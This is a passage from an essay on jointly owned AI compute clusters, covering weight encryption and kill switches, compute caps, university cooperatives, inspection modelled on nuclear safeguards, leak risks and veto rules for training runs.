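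The kill switches are there mainly in case the United States tries to seize the project. As a second precaution, the organisation would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would protect a stored model better than a running one, which needs its weights decrypted.

Members would also promise not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without permission. JUPITER would need more than three years to reach that level, but Colossus 2 could do it in about twenty days. Non-members that kept to the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. Members might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty on a major trading partner such as China.

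### Clusters that belong to their users

Universities already own computing facilities together. CINECA, a consortium of Italian universities and public bodies, runs Leonardo, one of EuroHPC's largest machines. SURF, a cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, runs the national supercomputer, Snellius. Five universities share a data centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, but mostly keep their own machines there. New York's Empire AI is another example.

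Users who own a cluster together know what their colleagues are working on, which helps them supervise one another informally. But any safety tests they voted for would delay their own projects, so they have less reason than a government to demand them. Government grants pay for much of the hardware, so the funder could require the tests instead. No cooperative appears to have built a cluster near the frontier, which would cost far more than a university could afford.

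### Inspection, leaks and deadlock

Joint owners have a right to know what their cluster is doing, including details of training runs that a single government could hide. Belfield points out that a joint project would have to tell its members when a run was due to start, how long it would last, and how much compute and which data it would use.

Countries can inspect one another for decades and stay on good terms. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites since 1991. Their inspectors count and measure nuclear material, and owners of a cluster could count chips and computing hours in much the same way. EuroHPC's hosts already must send the board an audit report and data on the use of computing time by 31 January each year. The board could also ask them to list every very large training run and to report each one when it starts.

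With more owners, a secret can also leak from more places. In the 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly owned Urenco, which enriched uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs, including German ones, and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

An AI project could share less than Urenco did. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one commenter wrote that the satellite organisation gave its members all the technical information, whereas an AI version could give them only encrypted pieces of the weights. The commenter also argued that joint membership removes countries' incentive to develop their own frontier AI. But inspectors need access to much of the same information a thief would want, so tighter secrecy among the owners would weaken their checks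 on each other.

Free-riding is easier to deal with. A state that paid nothing towards JUPITER has the same vote on access conditions as one that helped to buy it, and public researchers from that state can use the EU's share for free. Every state would have reason to wait for another to pay for safety tests. The board could avoid that by reserving 1% of the EU's share for testing, equivalent to about 120 of JUPITER's chips all year.

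When joint owners can't agree about a job, whether it runs depends on the default. At EuroHPC, an approved job goes ahead unless someone has both a rule and the power to stop it. The opposite default is technically possible. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, so any party could veto it.

Suppose nine owners each independently approved 95% of proposed runs. If all nine had to agree, only 63% of the runs (0.95⁹) would go ahead. If only six had to agree, nearly all the runs would go ahead, but three owners who had spotted a real danger could not stop a run. Owners could require unanimity only for the largest runs, where a mistaken approval would do the most harm, but owners racing a rival would least want to delay those runs.
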